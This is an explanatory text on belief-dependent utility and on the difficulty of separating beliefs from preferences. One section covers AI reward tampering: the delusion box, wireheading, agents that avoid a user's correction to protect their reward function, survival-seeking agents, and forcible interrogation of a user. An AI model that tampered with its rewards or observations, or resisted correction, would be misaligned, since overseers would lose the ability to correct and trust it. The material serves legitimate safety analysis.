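Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. A healthy person who plans for health gets 1, a sick person who plans for illness gets 0, and a sick person who plans for health gets −Ω. Anticipation has a weight of δ compared with results. Suppose a woman with a risk of p skips the test and believes that she is healthy. She gets δ from anticipation and, on average, (1 − p) − pΩ from results. If she takes the test, she will plan correctly, but she can look forward to health only if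 the result is good, so she expects δ(1 − p) + (1 − p). The test is therefore worth

p(Ω − δ)

to her, before any fee or trouble. If anticipation matters more to her than the cost of planning wrongly (δ > Ω), she will refuse even a free test, and by her own standards she is right to. If Ω is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, the test is worth 0.05 at a risk of 0.5 and 0.07 at a risk of 0.7. A trip to the clinic that cost her 0.06 would put her off at first, but not after she had developed some signs. In the study, people with more signs did take the test more often.

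The model fits people's stated risk less well. In its simplest version, where planning for illness when healthy is as bad as planning for health when ill, people with a 50 percent risk should be sure that they are healthy. Participants with about that risk rated it at 40 percent on average.

Huntington disease may also make people less aware of their own symptoms, which is the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Oster and colleagues point out that ratings hardly rose even among people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be too confused to answer, and that confusion would not consistently lower ratings. But being unaware of symptoms would lower them. It would not explain the refusals, so the refusals are better evidence of a motive than the ratings are.

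Golman and colleagues count such a refusal as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and would turn it down even if it were free. People who pay to remain ignorant meet this standard. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that the review describes, 5 percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes virus, and 16 percent did so for a second type that most of them considered more serious. Eil and Rao gave people preliminary feedback on their intelligence or attractiveness. Those who got bad news were less likely to want the full results, and some paid not to see them.

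Other cases are less clear. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18 percent of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Only 23 percent of these people, or about 4 percent of everyone who took a test, said they were afraid of the result. Ignorance can also serve as an excuse, since a man who does not know that he is infected can tell himself that he has nothing to disclose to a partner. If he avoids the result for that reason, his ignorance is a means to something else. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* observes that beliefs and preferences of this kind are hard to identify at the same time with existing theories.

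When the stock market has risen, investors are more likely to log in to their accounts several times over a weekend, although the market is closed and the figures cannot have changed. They learn nothing after the first look, so it is hard to find a practical motive for the later ones. Apparently they enjoy attending to what they already believe, and a utility function that contains only credences would not capture that enjoyment.

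### Beliefs chosen again and again

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a person acquires biased beliefs once and then updates them correctly as evidence comes in. *Updating Priors* (Koster 2023) describes a model in which she chooses her beliefs again in every period. Each time, she assumes that her existing beliefs are true and that she is distorting them for the first and only time.

For the investor above, the credence that would make him happiest is one and a half times what he takes the true chance to be. If he kept adopting that credence without new evidence, he would move from 0.4 to 0.6, then to 0.9, and then to certainty. Each step would make him happier if the credence he held before it were accurate. But once he is certain, his real payoff is −0.1 and his well-being is 0.05, less than the 0.08 he started with.

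*The Dynamics of Chosen Beliefs* (2024) derives a more varied pattern from the full model. People's optimism is fragile and they remain insecure in the areas of life that matter most to them, but it is dogmatic in areas that matter less. They may also put off getting information indefinitely. Someone could therefore never take a Huntington test, even though each time she only decided to wait a little longer.

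People also care about what they believe about themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews research on people who want to think of themselves as honest, clever or devoted to their families. In the framework it uses, the value of someone's future depends both on what she is really like and on what she believes she is like. The paper gives two reasons why the belief matters. A good opinion of oneself can be pleasant, either as self-esteem or because it promises a good future. It can also be useful, because it helps people persevere and makes it easier to convince others. In the second case the belief is a means, like the painting seller's confidence that the collector would come.

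Bénabou and Henkel admit that there is no sharp line between self-esteem and anticipation, because intelligent and hardworking people can usually expect a better future. But they note that people who are about to die still care a lot about their self-image and dignity. They have little left to look forward to and few people left to persuade, so their beliefs about themselves are among the best examples of beliefs valued for their own sake. The woman who wants to die confident would be another example.

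### The delusion box

The investor's utility depends on his beliefs, whereas many theoretical models of artificial agents make utility depend on the agent's observations, which gives the agent a different incentive.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents based on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. Each agent has a "delusion box", which lets it alter its observations before they reach it. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program that turns the true observation into whatever the agent would like to observe.

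| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal, which is part of what it observes | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal has been reached, the sooner the better | Yes, when faking them is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
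| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because its own fakes teach it little |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau compare two bounds on expected reward. Let P be the agent's credence that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum reward is 1. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P. If it doesn't, it expects at most Pr + (1 − P), since the reward could be as high as 1 in a world without a box. So trying the box is better once P is above 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 0.91 if r is 0.9. An agent that explores enough can become that confident. Ring and Orseau give arguments of this kind, rather than complete proofs, for all four agents.

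*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a simpler version without the uncertainty. If some action always produces an observed reward of 1, and honest work produces at most 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.1 in observed reward on each step of honest work. "Wireheading" refers to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the reward centres in their own brains. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment for reinforcement-learning agents, but not for agents without a reward signal.

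Despite the name, an agent that uses the box need not have any false beliefs. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone. Unlike the investor, who has a false belief without knowing it, this agent may know exactly what the box is doing and have accurate credences about everything outside the box. Its designers wanted it to care about the world, but it cares about a number it receives, so it may have no use for most of what it knows.

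A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box still has some use for facts about its own safety. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose program the environment can rewrite. In a simple case of this kind, the agent can use the box to get the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. They argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

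### Observations, beliefs and the modelled world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy based on how people seem to avoid deluding themselves. He gives the example of wanting his dogs to be happy. When they are out of sight, he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief rather than by what he can see. A film about happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he knows it is a film. An agent could likewise learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and calculate utility from the state of the modelled world.

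One of his examples is in effect a guessing game. A hidden variable, which we can picture as a switch, keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it always gets three guesses out of four right and gets the fourth right half the time, for an average score of 0.875. It can instead override its view and show itself any position it likes, but then it loses track of the switch and guesses right only half the time.

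We can extend the example to compare three kinds of utility function. Suppose the agent could also rewrite its beliefs to make itself always certain that its last guess was right, and then guess at random from then on.

| What the utility function counts | Watch the switch | Fake the observations | Rewrite its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations that match its guess | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its later credence that its guess was right | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
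| Guesses that match the switch, according to its present model | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that values matching observations fakes them. An agent that values its later credence gains nothing from faking observations, because it knows they are fake, but it would gain from tampering with its own beliefs. An agent that values matches with the modelled switch has no reason to fake observations or tamper with its beliefs, because it predicts that both would make its guesses worse, and its utility depends on those guesses.

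Like Alice with her umbrella, this agent wants accurate beliefs because they guide its choices. Hibbard points out that this reason disappears if the environment is completely predictable. Once the agent had an accurate model of such an environment, it would neither gain nor lose anything by covering its sensors.

The harder problem is specifying what the agent should care about before it has learned its model. If the designer writes "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent has to find what in its model corresponds to John Smith and his health. It may find nothing, or several things. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work there, but he acknowledges that the method will not work in every environment. He demonstrates it with two examples but does not prove that all agents of this type avoid self-delusion.

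A designer can also define utility over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function of this kind, and proves that an optimal policy exists. Because the history includes actions, such a function can penalise an agent for using a delusion box. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in its argument rewards only that policy, and a designer who knew the policy could program the agent to follow it directly.

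### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent may also be able to change its reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the program that calculates the reward mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits the user's square, but the agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain other squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent makes both rocks and diamonds give positive reward and then collects everything.

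The remedy they examine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed earlier, is for the agent to judge possible futures by its present reward function. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for state S under reward function Θ. An agent planning at time k adds up

R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of R(S_t; Θ_t)

over all later times t. It no longer gains anything by making a future reward function more generous, because its present one does the scoring.

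The agent's next action depends on whether it considers its own later choices. If it does, it foresees that it would stop collecting rocks after a correction, which is bad by its present standards, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Such an agent protects its reward function from corrections as well as from accidental changes.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. When the user corrects it, the agent accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again.

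A third design treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. This agent goes to the user as soon as it can, because the information is useful to it. But it relies on its designers' assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects their wishes. If those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also value information enough to get it by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user by force.

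These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it after all, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The painting seller was in a similar position with the dealer.

An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function can still fake its observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the present reward function counts diamonds in the image, it counts the pictures as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the remedy with Hibbard's idea and calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent that has taped pictures to its own lens knows that they are not diamonds.

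The agent must then judge future beliefs by its present model of the world as well, or it could gain by changing the model. Changing the model can also distort the reward by accident. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence in one state and 10 percent in another as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reversed the order of the numbers, a reward function that still read them in the old order would reward the opposite behaviour. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

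None of these designs helps to choose a good reward function. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function will pursue whatever that function rewards, including holding a belief. If the function rewarded the agent both for the diamonds being safe and for being confident that they were, the agent would have a reason to seek that confidence even when the evidence was against it.

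## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from utilities

The designers of a diamond-collecting agent can look up its reward function because they wrote it, but a doctor has to infer a patient's utility function and beliefs from what she does. Even a complete record of her choices may not be enough, because each choice depends on both, and a change in one can offset a change in the other, leaving her choices the same.

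### Betting on recovery

The obvious way to measure a credence is to offer bets. Suppose the sick woman accepts any bet that pays her $1 if she recovers and costs her estate less than $9 if she dies, but refuses if it would cost more than $9. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether she recovers or dies, her credence in recovery is 0.9, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9.

But a dollar may be worth more to her if she recovers, because then she can spend it herself. Utility is state-dependent when the same prize is worth more in some states of the world than in others. If a dollar is worth six times as much to her when she recovers, a credence of 0.6 leads to the same bets as a credence of 0.9 would if a dollar were worth the same either way. Suppose a bet pays x dollars if she recovers and costs y dollars if she dies. With a credence of 0.9 and no difference in the value of a dollar, her expected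 utility is 0.9x − 0.1y. With a credence of 0.6 and the sixfold difference, it is 0.6 × 6x − 0.4y = 3.6x − 0.4y. This is four times as much, so she expects to gain from the same bets in both cases.

Many other combinations fit as well:

| Credence in recovery | Value of a dollar if she recovers, compared with its value if she dies |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 81 |

So a woman who fully accepts her doctor's figure of 0.3 might bet like someone who is almost sure she will live. Tsakas (2022) explains in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that, in general, we can replace an agent's credences μ(s) with any others, μ̃(s), that don't rule out a state the original credences allow. We then multiply her utility in each state s by μ(s)/μ̃(s). Her choices among bets stay the same, because they depend only on the product of credence and utility in each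 state, which hasn't changed.

Scoring rules don't solve the problem if the penalties are in money. Suppose the woman with a credence of 0.6 has to name a number r and pay the Brier penalty in dollars, and a dollar is worth six times as much to her if the claim is true. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 6(1 − r)² + 0.4r², which is smallest when r is 0.9. A strictly proper rule rewards an honest report only if money has the same value to her whether or not the claim is true.

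Leonard Savage, whose theory derives credences from choices among bets, discussed this difficulty in letters with Robert Aumann, writing that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Some theorists have argued that it doesn't matter, because every combination in the table predicts the same bets.

Tsakas replies that people often want to know a credence for other purposes. He imagines the wife of a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease. She privately gives him a 0.1 chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would mean that her credence in his recovery was 0.9. But she values money 81 times as much if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. The insurer can predict her decisions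 without knowing this. Her husband's employer, however, wants to rely on her opinion, and will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 0.8. If the employer inferred her credence from her bets without accounting for how she values money, it would wrongly extend the contract.

Researchers can make the same mistake. Suppose an expert sees everything the wife has seen and puts the chance of recovery at 10 percent, while she reports 90 percent in a test with money at stake. An economist might conclude that she is deceiving herself, even though she also believes the chance is 10 percent.

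### Asking about the pill instead

Tsakas proposes to measure the wife's credence indirectly. Suppose her husband joins a trial in which half the patients get a promising drug and half get a placebo, and she doesn't know which he got. She values money more if he recovers. But once it is settled whether he recovers, she doesn't care which pill he took, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. We can therefore ask her to bet on which pill he took, first with bets that count only if he recovers, then with bets that count only if he doesn't.

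Suppose these bets show that her credence in the placebo is 0.125 if he recovers and 0.75 if he stays paralysed. She also knows that the overall chance of the placebo is 0.5. If x is her credence that he will recover now that he is in the trial, then

0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5

and x is 0.4. Her credence that he took the placebo and will recover is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.1, her credence in recovery if he took the placebo. As a placebo makes no difference to his chances, this is also the credence she had before the trial.

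The pill is what Tsakas calls a proxy. The method requires her to know the odds of each pill and to think that the pill and the recovery are related. One possible result, here the placebo, must leave her original credence unchanged. She must also not care which pill her husband took once she knows whether he has recovered. This condition would fail if the drug had lasting side effects. If there is no trial, we could tell her that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50 percent chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise.

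We cannot confirm from her bets that she has no stake in the pill, just as we could not confirm from them that money was worth the same to her in both states. A proxy helps because we can choose one for which the assumption is plausible. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, compares this to instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher who cannot measure an effect directly looks for another variable that influences the outcome by a single known route.

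The method would be harder to use on the sick woman herself. The wife's beliefs don't affect her husband's health, and Tsakas assumes that the husband does not know he is in a trial. But if the sick woman heard that a doctor had predicted her recovery, she might become more confident even if she knew he could be a charlatan, and her confidence would improve her real chances. Then every result would change her original credence.

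Once we know the wife's credence, her bets show how much more she values money if her husband recovers. Tsakas takes this as a measure of how much she prefers his recovery, which seems doubtful. A wife who had to pay for nurses might value money more if her husband stayed paralysed, even if she wanted him to recover more than anything. Adding a fixed amount to her utility if he recovers would not change any of her bets on his recovery, so the bets can't show how much she wants it.

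### Rotating probability into utility

Savage's theory also needs choices that nobody could face. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin controls the weather, so the agent has to imagine a world with different causes. Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without such gambles, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In their theory, an agent ranks propositions about the world as she believes it to be, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The swim might bring on a cramp, which might lead to drowning. According to Broome, each possibility can be divided further in this way without end, so no proposition has a utility independent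 of the agent's beliefs.

A ranking of propositions contains less information than a ranking of all conceivable gambles, and it makes probability and utility harder to separate. We can see this by drawing each event as an arrow from the origin of a graph. The arrow extends to the right by the event's probability, P, and upwards by Q, which is P times the event's utility. Its slope is therefore the event's utility, and the agent prefers events whose arrows have higher slopes. If two events cannot both happen, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "one or the other".

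Now rotate the whole graph anticlockwise by an angle θ:

P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

As long as every arrow still points to the right, the steeper of two arrows stays steeper, so the agent's preferences are unchanged. But each arrow now extends a different distance to the right and upwards than before, so the agent's probabilities and utilities are different. This transformation is called Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

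For example, a traveller has to take a left or a right path, and is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a splendid city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller hasn't decided yet, and gives each combination of path and world a probability of 0.25. The table shows a rotation of 30 degrees. The rotated probabilities add up to 0.87, so we divide all the P′ and Q′ values by 0.87, which does not affect the utilities.

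| Event | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right path in Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Left path in Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Going left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
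| Going right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

He goes left in both cases, but for different reasons. Before the rotation, his choice of path was not evidence about which world he was in. After it, going left is evidence for Right World, raising its probability to 0.32/0.43, or about 0.75, and going right is evidence for Left World. He has become a pessimist who thinks either path will probably take him to the worse of its two destinations. He also cares more about where he ends up. The difference in utility between the two paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. He still goes left because he wants so much to reach the city.

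A counterclockwise rotation by an angle θ multiplies the probability of an event with utility U by cos θ − U sin θ. Good events become less probable and bad ones more probable, and the utilities change to compensate. A clockwise rotation has the opposite effect and makes the agent an optimist.

### How far the rotation can go

Probabilities cannot be negative, so no arrow may turn past the vertical. At 45 degrees, the arrow for reaching the city would point straight up, giving that event zero probability. The traveller's preferences therefore allow rotations of less than 45 degrees in either direction.

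Broome sets out the general rule, which Bolker proved. Apart from rescaling, every alternative account of the agent's preferences changes her utilities from U to

(aU + b)/(cU + d)

where ad − bc is positive and cU + d is positive for every proposition. When c is zero, this is just a positive affine transformation and the probabilities don't change. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be zero, because otherwise cU + d would be negative somewhere. Unlimited utilities therefore prevent rotation altogether. But Broome says that it is hard to explain what an agent's preferences have to be like for this to be the case.

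Some comparisons of probability also stay the same under every rotation. A rotation multiplies the probabilities of events with the same utility by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Jeffrey's theory includes a test for whether two such events are equally probable. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, and either prefers C to both or prefers both to C. Suppose also that no two of the three can happen together. She will be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" exactly when A and B are equally probable.

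Suppose the sick woman has a credence of 0.3 in recovery, and dying unprepared has a utility of −0.2 for her. Rotating her preferences clockwise makes her more optimistic, but the rotation has to stop when an arrow reaches the vertical. The arrow for dying unprepared points downwards and gets there before the arrow for any better event. By then, her credence that she will recover if she prepares has risen only to about 0.77. We can therefore use rotation to describe a realistic woman as an optimist, but in this case we can't use it to turn a credence of 0.3 into one of 0.9.

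One objection is that the rotated traveller has absurd beliefs. He knows his choice of path has no effect on which world he is in, so it is odd for him to treat it as a clue. Causal decision theorists object to Jeffrey's theory on similar grounds. Broome illustrates their objection with twins who think alike and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets 0. In Jeffrey's theory, acting nicely has a higher utility for each twin, because it is evidence that her sister will be nice too. But each twin would get more by being nasty, whatever her sister does. Broome answers that the theory still works as an account of how good it would be for something to be true, even if it is not a guide to what to do. A twin who learned she was going to act nicely would have reason to be pleased.

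An observer could rule out the rotated account by requiring the traveller's credences about the worlds to be independent of his choice. He could also require them to fit the evidence. Both requirements are reasonable for a traveller who forms beliefs well, but the doctor is trying to find out whether his patient does. Savage's wider range of gambles rules out rotation without assuming that the traveller forms beliefs well. But it fixes the credences only if prizes have the same value in every state, so the problem of the six-times dollar remains.

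### Any goal can explain any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. But people make mistakes, and an observer who allows for mistakes can infer even less about their beliefs and utilities from their behaviour.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what someone does and infers her reward function, usually so that it can help her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model the person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. The planner includes her skill, biases and false beliefs. They assume the program already knows her policy, which is what she would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

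Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the policy. They then describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy perfectly. The last column of the table applies these pairs to a patient who cancels her appointment when the doctor is about to show her the survival figures.

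| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and cancels by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, so cancelling is no mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates cancelling, but always does what she hates most |

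Preferring simple theories, which is how scientists usually avoid silly ones, does little to rule out these silly accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns a program for any pair that fits the patient into a program for her policy. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

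A sensible account of the patient is probably much longer, because it has to specify what she wants and exactly how she goes wrong. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need details like these for every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one verdict over another adds information that the policy does not contain. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture rather than a proof.

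Simplicity provably cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. If we reverse the reward function and also have the planner reverse any reward function it receives, the two changes cancel out and the predicted behaviour stays the same. A patient who wants to live and mostly acts sensibly can therefore also be described as wanting to die and mostly acting against that wish. The second description is longer by little more than two minus signs, but a program that relied on it to give her what she wanted would kill her.

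Critics have objected that the same argument would apply to physics, where simplicity seems to work well. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and someone could invent degenerate pairs of those too. One reply is that physicists mainly need correct predictions, so pairs that predict the same things serve them equally well, whereas someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences has to choose between accounts that make the same predictions. *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do.

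Another objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program for a person's policy might calculate what she wants and then apply her biases, because that is roughly how the behaviour came about. A sensible pair would then be hardly longer than the degenerate ones, but it would only tie with them and with its own reversal, so we would still need some other reason to choose it. The conclusion also depends on the programming language, because the sensible pair could be the shortest of all in a language designed to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann think such a language would be unreasonable, though nobody has precisely defined a reasonable one.

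Looking inside the brain might not help. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would be useful. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless the model came with a rule for deciding which of its parts were beliefs, preferences or biases.

People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. For example, most people who heard that the patient had cancelled would assume that she wanted to live and was afraid of the figures. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to let a program infer the rest from data.

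### What choices about information can show

Economists who study belief-dependent utility usually assume that people choose sensibly given their tastes and beliefs. This assumption rules out the degenerate planners, but it is still hard to discover which beliefs a person enjoys.

People's choices of information cannot fully reveal their tastes over beliefs if they update correctly. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler showed this in 2006, as Enrico Salonia recounts in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*. This is because someone who updates correctly cannot expect a test to raise or lower her credence on average. For instance, a woman with an even chance of carrying the Huntington gene will have a credence of 1 or 0 after a conclusive test, which average to the 0.5 she started with.

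Suppose Ann and Beth are both in this position, and each gets the following utility from her credence that she is free of the gene:

| Credence | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ann likes being in doubt and finds either kind of certainty equally bad. Beth would most like to be sure that she is healthy. The test lowers Ann's utility from 0.25 to 0 and Beth's from 0.75 to an average of 0.5. Both lose 0.25, so they will refuse the test under the same conditions.

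If h is the credence, Ann's utility is h(1 − h) and Beth's is h(1 − h) + h. The average value of the extra h after any test equals its value before the test, so Ann and Beth will make the same choice about every test, including unreliable ones. Their choices show how they feel about their credence moving up or down, but not which credence they would like best.

Salonia avoids this problem by studying people who don't update correctly. If Beth tends to exaggerate good news, her average credence after a test no longer equals her credence before it, and the extra h affects her choices. His theory uses choices among what he calls contingent menus, which determine both what a person may learn and what she can then do. For example, an investor who opens her banking app sees prices and a balance. She learns something about the market from them, and they also determine what she can now buy or sell.

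The investor in his example enjoys believing that the market is good. The app may show her either conclusive evidence that the market is bad or a vaguer signal that it is either normal or good. She knows that she would treat the vague signal as proof of a good market and be tempted to invest too much. She might therefore want to look at the app but have an adviser lock in her investments beforehand. Someone who updated correctly would have no reason to restrict her own choices like this, so if the investor is willing to do it, that is evidence that she expects to distort what she learns.

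Salonia proves that a person's choices fit his model exactly when they satisfy eight axioms:

- She can rank any two contingent menus, and her rankings are transitive.
- Her rankings are continuous, so a strict preference survives small enough changes.
- If she prefers one contingent menu to another, she still does after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third, provided that any menu they share with the third carries the same information in both.
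- She prefers some outcome to another.
- If she would rather choose from one menu than from another, a menu that combines the two is no better than the first and no worse than the second. Extra options can tempt her, but they can't help.
- She feels no temptation when the same option is best both on the information she receives and on the information she would most like to receive.
- Her ranking of menus of outcomes does not depend on the state in which she gets to choose from them.
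- Each state makes a difference to some choice.

The temptation axiom connects her updating with her tastes more than any other axiom does. It implies that she distorts information only towards what she would like to hear, so any other kind of error would violate the theory.

If the axioms hold, her choices reveal her original credences, the information she would most like to receive, and her tastes over outcomes and information, the last up to a positive affine transformation. They also show how strongly distorted beliefs tempt her, unless she already has the information she wants and there is nothing to distort.

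This is much more than choices among tests can show, but it requires many assumptions. The axiom about states excludes the paralysed man's wife, who values money more if he recovers. The theory also requires the person to foresee that she will distort what she learns. Salonia cites evidence that most people whose plans change over time are at least partly aware that this happens. But Brunnermeier and Parker's investor does not know that he is biased, so he would see no reason to hire an adviser to restrain him.

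A simpler way to learn more from choices is to use people's inconsistency. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares humans with ChatGPT in experiments where the task is to say which of two cages a sample came from. If someone always picks the cage she thinks more likely, we learn only whether her credence in that cage is above or below one half, and many wrong credences would lead to the same perfect answers. If her choices are partly random, she will waver more often when her credence is close to one half, so how often she picks each cage gives us information about her credence. Under certain assumptions, this is enough to identify her beliefs if the experiment also varies the starting probability of each cage from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Identifying them can still be hard in practice when the choices are very noisy.

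### The patient's two tests again

The doctor's two tests were to offer his patient a drug in place of her confidence and to show her the survival figures.

She gets 0.35 if she takes the drug and gives up her confidence, and 0.28 plus whatever the belief is worth to her for its own sake if she refuses. Accepting therefore shows that the belief is worth less than 0.07 to her for its own sake. This assumes that the drug replaces everything else the belief does for her, that she believes what the doctor tells her about it, and that she chooses what she expects to be best. It also assumes that she would rather live than die, which nobody would normally question but her behaviour alone does not prove.

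A refusal is harder to interpret, because she may value the belief for its own sake or may have misjudged her odds. To find out which, the doctor needs to measure her credence separately. Bets on her survival are not a reliable measure, since money may be worth more to her if she lives. He could use a proxy, but only if asking the questions does not change her confidence.

Suppose she looks at the survival records, in which seventy of a hundred patients died, and then calls a lawyer. Her credence may have fallen, but a woman with a credence of 0.9 would also prepare if dying unprepared lowered her utility by more than 0.5. If the doctor mentioned families who had spent years in court because there was no will, he may have changed how much she minds dying unprepared rather than how likely she thinks it is. The test works only if the figures change her beliefs but not her values.

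If the patient reads the records and does nothing, she may have distorted what they show. In Salonia's model, a person can reinterpret whatever the evidence leaves open, but cannot deny what it rules out. Thirty of the hundred other patients in the records lived, and nothing there proves that she will not live too, so she can still believe that she will.

If she cancels the appointment, that does not show that she values confidence for its own sake. If she sincerely thought 0.9 was the right credence, she would expect the folder to leave her credence at 0.9 on average. If her pleasure in the belief also rose in proportion to her credence, she would have no reason to stay away. So she probably either suspects that the figures are worse than she has been telling herself, or would lose more from a fall in her confidence than she would gain from an equal rise.

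The doctor could look for such a suspicion by offering her an arrangement like the investor's. Before she opens the folder, she can instruct her lawyer to draw up a will if the records put her risk of death above 50%. If she prefers this to deciding after she reads them, she probably expects to explain the figures away. If she sees no need for the instruction, she may be unbiased, or she may be as unaware of her bias as Brunnermeier and Parker's investor.

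## When two utility functions count as the same

The sick woman's utility is 1 if she recovers and 0 if she dies. She would make the same choices if these numbers were 10 and 4, provided that preparing subtracted 0.3 instead of 0.05 and dying unprepared subtracted 1.2 instead of 0.2. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. Other differences between utility functions are differences in what agents want, and telling the two kinds apart takes some work.

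### What gambles settle

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, some utility function represents them. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that we can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant, but change nothing else. The gambles come with stated odds, so nobody has to infer the agent's credences. (When we have to infer those too, more can vary, as the rotated traveller showed.)

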